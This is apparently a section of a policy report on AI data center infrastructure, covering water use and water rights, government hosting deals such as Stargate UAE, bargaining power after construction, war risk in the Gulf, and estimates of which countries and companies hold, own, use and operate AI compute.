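Power plants use water too. Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate it to cool their steam, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose it to evaporation. Wind and solar farms need almost none. *Data Centers and Water* (Cochran, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2026), a study for Oregon policymakers, cites an estimate that US data centers consumed 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, while the power plants supplying them consumed 211 billion. The data centers used about 176 million megawatt-hours of electricity that year. The environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper (2026) gives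 a figure of 100 million gallons a year per 100 MW for a newer AI site.

| Where the water goes | Gallons consumed per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| On site, Meta's campus in Prineville, Oregon, 2024 | 41 |
| On site, US average, 2023 | 97 |
| On site, 100 MW AI data center at full load (Columbia Riverkeeper) | 114 |
| On site, if evaporation removed all the heat | 390 |
| Power plants, US data center average, 2023 | 1,200 |
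| Power plants, northwestern US grid, 2020 | 2,510 |
| Power plants supplying Prineville, 2024 | 11,000 |

Only the first row is based on one site's reported water use, and even that figure rests on an assumption that 80% of the water Meta took in evaporated. The last two rows cover much the same grid but differ more than fourfold, probably because researchers disagree about how much of a reservoir's evaporation to attribute to electricity.

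The on-site figures matter more in a local dispute over water, because the power plant may be in another river basin and the plant's owner, rather than the data center's, needs the right to that water. Annual averages can still mislead a town, because a data center needs the most water on hot days, when rivers are often low.

### Four kinds of water right

A water right normally lets its holder use water without owning the river or aquifer it comes from. The details vary a great deal between places, but most rights that matter to a data center resemble one of these:

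| Right | How long it lasts | Whether the holder can sell it | What happens in a drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riparian: comes with land beside a river or lake | As long as the holder owns the land | Usually only with the land | All holders cut back to a reasonable share |
| "First in time": goes to whoever first put the water to use | Indefinitely, if the holder keeps using it | Usually, but the state must approve a new use or place | The newest rights lose water first |
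| Groundwater permit | From a few years to indefinitely | Often, with approval | Regulators may limit pumping or refuse new permits |
| Contract with a city supplier | Years or decades | Usually only with the city's consent | Depends on the city's own rights and rationing rules |

Riparian rights are common in the eastern United States, where many states now require permits as well. Most western states use the first-in-time rule, and Oregon applies it to groundwater as well as rivers. A holder who stops using the water for several years can lose the right, which makes water rights harder to hoard than grid connections. Cities are the main exception, as states often give them decades to start using all the water they have rights to.

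That exception can help a data center get water before older users. Suppose a river normally supplies 12 million gallons a day. A city has a 1910 right to take 7 million but uses only 4 million, and farmers have a 1950 right to take 5 million. A new data center needs the remaining 3 million. If the data center gets its own right and a drought cuts the river to 8 million, the city and the farmers take 4 million each and the data center gets nothing. If it buys from the city instead, the city can take its full 7 million and supply the data center with 3 million, leaving the farmers with 1 million.

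Cochran and colleagues warn about this effect in Oregon, where many of the rights that protect fish are also newer ones. They also distinguish "paper water", the amount that rights allow people to take, from "wet water", the amount that is physically there. Few places in Oregon have enough water to meet everyone's needs, especially in summer.

### Google's agreement with The Dalles

Google opened its first company-owned data center in 2006 in The Dalles, an Oregon city that now has about 16,200 people. The campus used 104 million gallons of water in 2012 and 434 million in 2024, according to city records reported in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026). In 2025 it used nearly 550 million gallons, almost 40% of the city's total, according to *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (OregonLive, 2026).

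Part of the water supply had previously gone to another industry that needed cheap power. An aluminium smelter opened in the city in 1958, and its pumping helped lower the water table so far that the state declared a critical groundwater area the next year. The smelter closed in 2000, and groundwater levels recovered. Google bought the land and rights to pump groundwater there in 2016.

In 2021 Google wanted to construct two more data centers but was unwilling to commit the money without assurances about water. The City of The Dalles' *Infrastructure Agreement* (2021) sets out what each side promised:

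- Google gives the city rights to 6.01 cubic feet of groundwater per second, or 3.88 million gallons a day.
- Google builds eight water and sewer projects and hands them over. The company's spending on water infrastructure came to about $28.5 million.
- The city provides a "sufficient, reliable, and adequate" water supply "within its reasonable ability to do so". The expected volumes are in a confidential exhibit.
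- The agreement lasts for up to 15 years, so it ends by late 2036. Google can transfer it to an affiliate but needs the city's written consent to transfer it to anyone else.

Google therefore gave up a right with no end date for a promise that lasts 15 years at most, which is close to the opposite of hoarding. In return, it got treated water from a system with several sources, and the city took on running the wells. A rival could in principle buy water from the same city, but the confidential exhibit makes it hard to know how much is left.

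The rights are also worth less than their stated volume suggests. Pumping 3.88 million gallons a day would take about 4,350 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). A city official told Oregon's public broadcaster (OPB, 2021) that users could take 5,500 acre-feet a year from the aquifer without causing a decline and were taking about 1,800. Adding full use of the new rights would exceed that limit by about 650 acre-feet a year.

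One of Google's projects stores treated winter water underground for use in summer. Columbia Gorge News reports that the project will give the city about 100 million extra gallons a year, which a Google manager described as a surplus beyond what the new data centers will need. A surplus would benefit the city, but outsiders can't easily check the claim because the volumes Google expected to need are confidential. Google's use grew by slightly more than 100 million gallons between 2024 and 2025.

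The city wants to more than triple the size of its reservoir, which would require 150 acres of national forest. Officials say the expansion is unrelated to Google, and the city has had rights to the water for more than a century (Sierra Club, *Data Centers Are Hogging This Town's Water*). But the city's population has grown by only 12% since 2012, while Google's water use had more than quadrupled by 2024. It seems unlikely that the city would need so much storage so soon without its largest customer. In December 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill to transfer the land, but it had not become law by late September 2026 (Hough, 2026, *Action Needed to Stop the HR 655 Mt. Hood Land Grab*).

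Not every city depends on one customer like this. In Hillsboro, near Portland, data centers used about 111 million gallons in 2025, only 1.76% of the city's water (City of Hillsboro, 2026). The share is small because other industries there use far more.

### Data centers in dry places

Meta's campus in Prineville, a small city in Oregon's high desert, has more than four times the floor area of Google's in The Dalles but consumed less than a fifth as much water in 2024, 70 million gallons compared with 361 million. Meta can rely mostly on outside air for cooling because Prineville's climate is cool for much of the year. Google's figure is lower than the 434 million gallons in The Dalles' city records because it leaves out water that returned to the sewers.

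Even so, Prineville needed more storage. Meta built a system there that can put about 300 million gallons a year underground, three times as much as the one in The Dalles. The system uses groundwater that would otherwise help feed the Crooked River, so the city releases water from a reservoir when fish need it. The terms for getting water in Prineville include replacing some of what the city takes and paying for pipes and wells.

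The Gulf states have little fresh water and very hot weather. *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) argues that their oil and gas let them compensate for the climate with more energy-intensive cooling. The United Arab Emirates ranks first in the Carnegie model, which supports this argument, because a country with so little fresh water could hardly rank first if data centers needed a large supply of it.

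Scarce water hasn't deterred developers in Oregon either. Cochran and colleagues point out that some of the state's data center clusters are in or near areas where regulators restrict groundwater use.

### Using electricity in place of water

Companies often describe their cooling as "closed-loop", which means the same liquid circulates past the chips again and again. This saves a lot of water only if the loop also releases its heat without evaporation. A dry cooler does that by blowing outside air over pipes, much like a car radiator. On hot days, the system may also need refrigeration, which uses more electricity.

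Google (2023) reports that its second campus in The Dalles, which uses water, needs 6% more electricity than its computers use, compared with a global industry average of 57%. The average includes many old and inefficient sites, so most of the difference probably has nothing to do with water.

Suppose that a new site with dry cooling needs 20% extra electricity, a figure chosen only for illustration. If both sites have a 100 MW grid connection:

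- with evaporation, 100 ÷ 1.06 = 94 MW is left for computers
- with dry cooling, 100 ÷ 1.20 = 83 MW is left

The dry site can run about 12% less compute. If its value falls in proportion, a $10 billion site like the one in the Carnegie model would lose about $1.2 billion, which is more than an 18-month delay costs in that model.

The loss is much smaller if the owner can get more power. Running the same computers would take about 13% more electricity. Doubling the electricity price costs the Carnegie site $441 million, so 13% more electricity should cost about $60 million, plus the price of the extra equipment. Water is therefore worth about 20 times as much to a data center that can't get a larger power connection. Newer chips that tolerate warmer liquid could narrow the gap, because outside air can then do more of the cooling without refrigeration.

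### Bargaining over water

The price of water is unlikely to stop anyone from building a data center. If the 100 MW site in the Carnegie model consumed water at the rate Columbia Riverkeeper gives, it would earn about $24 per gallon, while city water typically costs around a cent per gallon. Data centers also use little water compared with farms, which account for 78% of Oregon's water use. Cochran and colleagues calculate that the water Google consumed in The Dalles in 2024 would have watered 388 acres of cherry trees. Where the law allows water rights to be sold, a data center could buy them from a few farms if regulators accepted the new use.

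A city has the most power before construction starts. It can refuse to supply water to a site, require dry cooling, or ask for wells and storage in return, as The Dalles did. A refusal can end a project in that city, and starting again elsewhere may delay the developer by a year or more. But developers can usually choose another site or cooling method, so it would take many refusals or a wider ban to affect who holds frontier compute.

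Once the data center opens, the city starts to depend on it. Google pays seven times as much tax as the county's next-largest taxpayer, Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?* reports, even though its agreements with the city and county cut the property taxes on its data centers by 92%. Ehrlich (2026), in *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*, reports that Google paid the city's legal fees when the city fought a newspaper's request for the company's water records. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, after the city settled and released the records, Google said it would stop treating the water use of individual US sites as a trade secret.

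Richard Mays, the mayor of The Dalles, has praised Google for keeping its commitments but says he doesn't look forward to more data centers there. The city could probably refuse another expansion fairly easily. Cutting off water to the existing campus after the agreement expires would be far harder, because the city would lose its largest water customer and much of its tax revenue. The water rights it got from Google strengthen its position in negotiating the next agreement but give it no say in which AI models Google runs.

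## Agreements between governments and companies to host data centers

The Dalles had more power over Google before construction than it has now, because it has come to depend on the company's taxes. National governments make similar bargains on a larger scale, but they can also pass laws, give orders to utilities and seize a site. A company that has invested billions of dollars in a foreign country may therefore lose bargaining power after construction.

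### What each side offers

Host governments offer some mix of land, electricity, permits, tax relief and money. Britain promises discounted power and quicker planning decisions in its AI Growth Zones, and the government hopes the zones will bring grid connections forward by up to five years. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden have offered combinations of low energy taxes, fast permits and spending on the grid. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI sites first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who describe these offers, think governments should focus on speed and avoid subsidizing an already rich industry.

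At the 6% discount rate used in the financial model, opening a site five years late reduces its value by about a quarter (1 − 1/1.06⁵), while losing the usual state tax incentives reduces a US site's value by about 3%. Faster permitting also costs a government little, whereas a tax break reduces its revenue for years.

In return, the company brings chips, engineers, AI models and customers. Advanced Nvidia chips need a US export license to enter many countries, so the US government can attach its own conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips. Many deals to host data centers outside the United States therefore involve the US government as well as the company and the host state.

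### The US–UAE agreement

On May 15, 2025, the presidents of the United States and the UAE unveiled plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) and later reports describe the main terms:

- The UAE provides 10 square miles of land and power from nuclear, solar and gas plants. G42, an Emirati AI company, builds the campus.
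- American companies help operate it. The agreement reserves its compute for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and the two governments promise to strengthen checks on customers.
- The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).
- The United States would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

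For the first year, chips for companies like G42 still needed licenses. US officials argued over these licenses, partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, removed the need for many of the licenses when it took effect on July 10, 2026.

The rule keeps the general license requirement for the UAE but exempts named recipients. UAE government agencies can now import advanced AI chips without a license, though state-owned corporations and government contractors can't use that exemption. American companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also qualify, as do G42 and a related company, Core42, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

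G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their exemption. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define what becoming a U.S. company means. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the country's leading AI company. Yet G42 may have to become a U.S. company to keep easy access to chips for its own campus.

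The US government gave both military and commercial reasons for the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for American operations against Iran and its efforts to keep sensitive technology from the wrong users. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its investment at home with investment in US AI infrastructure.

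*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) says it is unclear what the United States got in return. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the rule because of reported concerns about technology reaching China. She also said that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump cryptocurrency company. Military help and political favors are hard to price, so outsiders can't easily tell which side got the better deal.

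### Who controls Stargate UAE

The first part of the planned 5 GW campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project costing about $30 billion. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete by December 8, 2026. That 200 MW is 4% of the campus's planned capacity, and the completed buildings may not have working chips yet.

| Form of control | Who holds it at Stargate UAE |
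|---|---|
| Ownership of the site | G42, which is building it |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle, under the plan announced in May 2025 |
| Use | OpenAI and other customers that meet the agreement's conditions |
| Law | The UAE, because the site is on its territory, and the United States, through its companies and export rules |
| Ability to cut off compute | The UAE through electricity, the operators through the cloud service, and the United States through future chips |

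The UAE gets access to AI as well as rent. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the completed project could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. But even with the data center, the agencies would depend on the companies that supply those models.

The UAE could also gain influence by investing in AI companies. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and regional funds are reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A minority stake could last longer than any one data center, though it wouldn't let a fund choose which models OpenAI trains.

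The full campus would strain the UAE's power supply, since it could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). A government that gives the campus priority may eventually have to justify higher prices or longer waits to other customers.

### Deals in Saudi Arabia, France and India

Saudi Arabia has larger ambitions but much more left to pay for. Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW of capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Humain says construction is on schedule despite the war (*Gulf data center projects press ahead despite the risks of war*, 2026). At the typical prices given by Epoch AI, 6 GW would cost over $260 billion, about 100 times the initial amount Humain is seeking.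 Saudi Arabia also didn't get the new export status that the UAE received, so chip exports to Humain generally still need US approval.

MGX, an Emirati fund linked to G42, is backing a joint venture worth more than $30 billion to build a large AI campus near Paris. Its partners include the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI developer Mistral and Nvidia. French and EU law will apply to the site, so the UAE will be exposed to foreign law much as American companies are in Abu Dhabi. The project also lets France build with Gulf money without the risks of a site in the Gulf.

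India is offering data center operators a 20-year tax holiday. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it could save an eligible 100 MW site more than $500 million, about as much as a one-year delay costs a US site in their model. The later savings depend on future Indian governments keeping the promise, but a company would get some of the benefit even if the holiday ended early.

### Leases on US federal and military land

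The US government can also lease its own land to data center companies. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory. That October the Air Force invited proposals for data centers on about 3,100 acres at five bases. Federal sites can offer large areas of land, existing security and sometimes a strong power connection. But companies still have to find enough electricity, and the local grid's limits still apply.

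A military lease can give the government unusual power over its tenant, because the main federal law on such leases, section 2667 of Title 10, normally requires a clause that lets the government revoke the lease at any time. Officials can leave the clause out if they decide that would help national defense or the public interest. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in money or in kind.

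Banks would be reluctant to finance a $44 billion site that the government could close at will, so a developer would presumably insist on removing or limiting the revocation clause. Otherwise, the government could threaten to end the lease after the company had built the site. The change would make the government more like an ordinary landlord, although it would still regulate the tenant.

### How bargaining power changes after construction

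In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" to describe how bargaining power shifts from a company to the host government after the company invests. Before investing, the company can choose another country, so the host has to offer attractive terms. Once the company has built a mine or developed an oil field, it can't take the investment away. The host also learns more about the business and needs less help from the company. The host can then demand higher taxes, a share of ownership or the whole project.

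Saudi oil is a classic example of a host government gradually taking ownership from a foreign company. In 1933 the kingdom gave an American company a 60-year concession. Once the company had established production, the Saudi government got half of the profits in 1950, a 25% stake in 1973, 60% in 1974 and full ownership by 1980. The oil fields stayed in Saudi Arabia regardless of who owned the company, and the kingdom could hire people to extract the oil.

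A data center loses value much faster than an oil field. Suppose a company builds a 1 GW site at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. If the hardware loses its value evenly over four years and the rest over 15, the company has this much left at risk:

| Time after opening | Computing hardware ($ billion) | Rest of site ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
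|---|---|---|---|
| Opening day | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| 2 years | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| 4 years, before replacing chips | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 years, after replacing chips | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 8 years, before replacing chips again | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The host's bargaining position is strongest just after new chips arrive. Four years later, the company has to decide whether to spend another $30 billion there, so the host again has a reason to treat it well. Old chips keep some value, and the company could move them if the host allowed it, so the actual swings in bargaining power would be smaller. A company could reduce them further by replacing a quarter of its chips every year, so that the host would always risk losing the next delivery.

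The theory has also fit less well outside mining and oil. *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (Kobrin 1987) studied more than 500 subsidiaries of American manufacturers. It found that bargaining power affected the terms companies got, but it didn't find the steady loss of power that Vernon described. AI data centers are more like factories that keep needing technology from their parent company than like oil fields.

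A host state that seized a data center would need engineers, software, spare parts and model updates as well as chips. The operator could also shut down its cloud service remotely, probably within hours. A ban on new chips works much more slowly, because the chips already installed keep running. In a crisis lasting a few days, the host and the operator have the most immediate power, since the host can switch off the electricity or send soldiers to the building. Over five years, the chip supplier's government probably has more power than either.

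On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to five countries that already have data centers: Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licenses for chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption in the five countries. A Malaysian owner could therefore need a license to replace its chips while an American competitor in Malaysia does not.

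At Stargate UAE, much of the money at risk may belong to the host country. G42 is building the site, and the UAE has promised to invest in American data centers that the US government can regulate. If G42 and other Emirati investors pay for most of the construction, the UAE can't easily withdraw once the buildings are finished. Vernon's theory would then predict that the UAE loses bargaining power, because it owns expensive buildings that are worth little without American chips.

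### Promises not to change the law

Companies often try to protect themselves from a host government's growing power with stabilization clauses, which are contract terms that limit how future laws affect them. A "freezing" clause keeps the law as it stood at signing for that company. A milder kind lets the government change the law but requires it to compensate the company for the cost.

The agreements for the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan oil pipeline included the milder kind of stabilization clause, which required Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey to restore the investors' financial position if new laws harmed the project. After Amnesty International warned that this could discourage human rights and environmental rules, BP's consortium promised in 2003 not to use the clause against certain rules of this kind.

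Under a similar clause, an AI company might demand that the host government pay the cost of complying with later rules, such as requirements to test dangerous models or report large training runs. The public terms of the US–UAE agreement cover chips, customers and investment. G42 and its partners have not published the site contract for Stargate UAE, so it is unknown whether it includes a promise to freeze Emirati tax or AI law.

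Investment treaties also protect companies. The two governments that sign one promise to treat each other's investors fairly and not to seize their property without compensation. Many treaties let a company take the host government to international arbitration instead of relying on local courts.

India lost such a case to the telephone company Vodafone. In 2012 it changed its tax law retroactively, which revived a tax demand on Vodafone of about $2 billion that the Indian Supreme Court had rejected. Vodafone sued through a Dutch subsidiary under a treaty between India and the Netherlands, and the tribunal ruled for Vodafone in 2020. India repealed the retroactive tax the next year. By then it had withdrawn from most of its older investment treaties, so a company relying on the new tax holiday would need to check whether any treaty protects it.

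The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain but none with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or India. An American company might get protection by owning its site through a subsidiary in another country, as Vodafone did. But arbitration usually ends with an award of money, and it takes years. The eight years between India's tax change and Vodafone's victory would cover two generations of chips. An AI developer that lost its compute for that long might lose its customers even if it won its case.

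### Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf

No contract or treaty with a host government could have protected Amazon from the Iranian drones that damaged three of its data centers on March 1, 2026, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted more than six months later.

Iran also threatened Stargate UAE. In April, its armed forces published a video with a map purportedly showing the site. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was a target during the war. A nearby base can make a data center easier to defend, but it can also give an enemy another reason to attack the area.

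According to Reuters, the UAE is now likely to spread most of the planned 5 GW of data center capacity across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, air defenses and backup cooling. The first phase is expected to continue at its original site with extra protection, and G42 says work is progressing as planned. Spreading the computers out would limit the damage from any single attack, but each new site would need its own power connection and defenses.

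Phillips-Robins and colleagues model how a war might change the value of a 100 MW site in the UAE.

| Scenario | Added delay | Increase in construction costs, excluding computing hardware | Annual war insurance, as a share of capital cost | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

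In a prolonged war, the UAE would fall from first to sixth among the ten countries. But a loss of 7.8% compared with the United States wouldn't stop every project. A company with Gulf investors, or one that couldn't get power elsewhere, might still build there.

The model may understate the cost of insurance. One estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite put wartime cover in the Gulf at $5 million for every $100 million insured, 19 times its earlier price. If that were an annual rate, fully insuring a site costing $4.4 billion would add $220 million a year. Over twelve years, discounted at 6%, that comes to about $1.8 billion, or 18% of the value of a $10 billion site. Prices would probably fall after the fighting, and a company might insure only part of the site. Still, a few years of cover at wartime prices could cost more than a long construction delay.

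The scenarios also leave out the destruction of the site. Insurance could pay for a new building, but it couldn't immediately replace the compute. A company with data centers in several countries could move some of its work to other sites, while one with most of its compute in the Gulf might have nowhere to move its work.

### The dispute over building in the Gulf

Supporters of building in the Gulf can point to fast permits, plentiful energy and governments with money to invest. The UAE is also within 2,000 miles of nearly half the world's population, so American companies could serve customers across several continents from there. But in the Carnegie model, data centers in the UAE get power only two months sooner than those in the United States, and even a short war would erase that lead. The better argument is that the Gulf adds money and electricity that American sites may not be able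 to get.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that the United States should work with Gulf countries but warn against relying on them too heavily. They point to these governments' ties with China, their interest in using AI for surveillance and the danger of war. They also doubt that the region can build enough. The Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. At full load, the UAE's 5 GW and Saudi Arabia's 6 GW would use about 96 terawatt-hours a year, or 12% of the Gulf's 2023 total. That would be a large increase for the region but would power only a small part of the world's AI data centers.

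One proposal is a coalition of democracies whose members could speed up approvals for each other's data centers, invest together in scarce materials and share safety research. The United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone.

Despite that figure, the coalition may not have spare power where companies need it, and many of its members build slowly. In June 2025, Stargate Abilene received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for large AI data centers. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips, but the Commission hadn't issued its formal call for proposals. A year after the expressions of interest, construction of the European centers had not begun. The coalition would make American companies less dependent on the Gulf only if its members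 became much faster at approving sites and connecting them to power.

Brookings focuses more on which kinds of work to place in each country than on how much to build abroad. A company could serve nearby customers from foreign sites and train its most advanced models at home. This would limit what a host country could interrupt. But it wouldn't fully protect the models from theft, because running a model usually requires a copy of its weights (the numbers that training produces) at the site.

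Brookings also warns that the United States might have to defend foreign data centers it depends on. Hardening a site is expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. This concern seems stronger than the fear that today's agreements can no longer be reversed. Only about 4% of the UAE campus has finished buildings, and officials are reconsidering where to put most of the rest. But if companies install several gigawatts of their newest chips there, replacing that compute elsewhere could take years.

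The Gulf states have their own reasons to accept these risks. They want income that doesn't depend on oil, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Domestic compute could also make a government less likely to lose access in a crisis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a group of large hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, because the hosts could hurt users by taking a small share of the world's compute offline.

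Data center hosts differ from oil exporters, which can leave their oil underground and sell it later. Idle chips lose value every month, and the host would need foreign suppliers to replace them. The license-free chips for the UAE's own agencies may matter more for the country's independence than the much larger campus for American companies. The agencies can choose how to use their chips, but the US government could still change the rules before they need new ones.

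## Which countries and companies hold the compute

The UAE will host far more compute than its own agencies can direct, but step 4 of the argument requires that whoever holds a site or its power also controls the compute there. There are now estimates of where the world's AI chips are, who owns them, who operates the sites and who uses them. If step 4 were right, these estimates should mostly identify the same countries and companies.

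### Where the chips are

In early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2025) bases these shares on a dataset of 500 systems. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world total, according to the paper, so a country that hides its systems could have a larger share than it appears to.

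The European Union has less than 5% of AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI sites together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no large publicly known AI site in operation.

Customs records give a similar result. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so researchers can track exports from there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. In the first half of 2026, the US share of new compute was 78%, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the compute,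 its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Some published US shares are much lower because they count something else.

| What is counted | US share |
|---|---|
| Operating data centers of all kinds, by number | 45% |
| Capacity of hyperscale data centers, 2025 | 54% |
| AI compute since 2022 | 72% |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% |
| New AI compute, first half of 2026 | 78% |

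The 45% comes from a report by the insurer Allianz Trade, summarized in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. That figure gives a small server building the same weight as Stargate Abilene. The 54% comes from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, and measures the capacity of all very large data centers. Many of these store files, stream video or run ordinary business software, so a country could have plenty of them and hardly any advanced AI chips.

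### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, mostly in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the top US hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

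The total for the five companies is more reliable than the split between them. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half, but Epoch AI has to divide that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. The trend may also be slowing, since Nvidia said its smaller customers grew faster than the hyperscalers in the quarter ending January 2026.

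China's share by ownership is about half its share by location, and smuggling could explain most of the difference. The ownership figure leaves out chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The world total was then equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so adding the median would raise China's share from 5% to between 8% and 9%.

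SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which points to the upper half of that range. If the figure refers to the power of the computing equipment, and the chips' efficiency is between that of an H100 and Nvidia's recent average, 1.5 GW is equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 million H100s. Some of these chips may have arrived in 2026, after the period Epoch AI's estimate covers.

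### Who uses the compute

OpenAI owns very little hardware, but it probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. The estimates in this table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026).

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
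| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centers |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first. OpenAI's figure is better supported. The company disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity, which Epoch AI converted to a chip count using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million chips, within 6% of the first result.

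The figure for Anthropic depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI is a competitor and might have reasons to misstate the number. At 1.4 GW, Anthropic would have had 74% of OpenAI's power, although it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year and that the Amazon and Google chips it rents may be cheaper.

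The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, under 40% of the roughly 16 million then in operation. The rest went to smaller developers, social media feeds, cloud customers and many other uses. Google owned about three times as much compute as its AI laboratory DeepMind used, and rented some of the remainder to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

Renting can leave a developer without full control of the compute that runs its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for Microsoft customers, which may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI rents in total. OpenAI can't move those chips to research, but it decides what to train on the chips it rents. These figures are strong evidence that owning a site or its chips doesn't give a company control of their use, at least while a lease lasts.

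### Who operates sites outside the United States

Under the nationality principle, a government's legal reach abroad depends on how many foreign data centers its companies operate. To measure this, Richardson and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, about computing projects in each of 193 countries in mid-2024. They then read the sources and searched by hand where the tool found nothing clear. They recorded 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it.

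| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Company from another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate relatively few of the projects but many of the most expensive ones. They account for 75% of investment in projects with a known operator. Their share of all investment could be from 48%, if they operate none of the other projects, to 84%, if they operate all of them.

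The study's search prompt specified "sovereign compute projects", which probably turned up more government-backed projects than commercial ones. Its coverage of China is poor because the Chinese government and companies publish little about their sites. Investment is only a rough measure of compute, and some of the planned projects may never open. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the plans for Stargate UAE and most of today's other gigawatt-scale projects.

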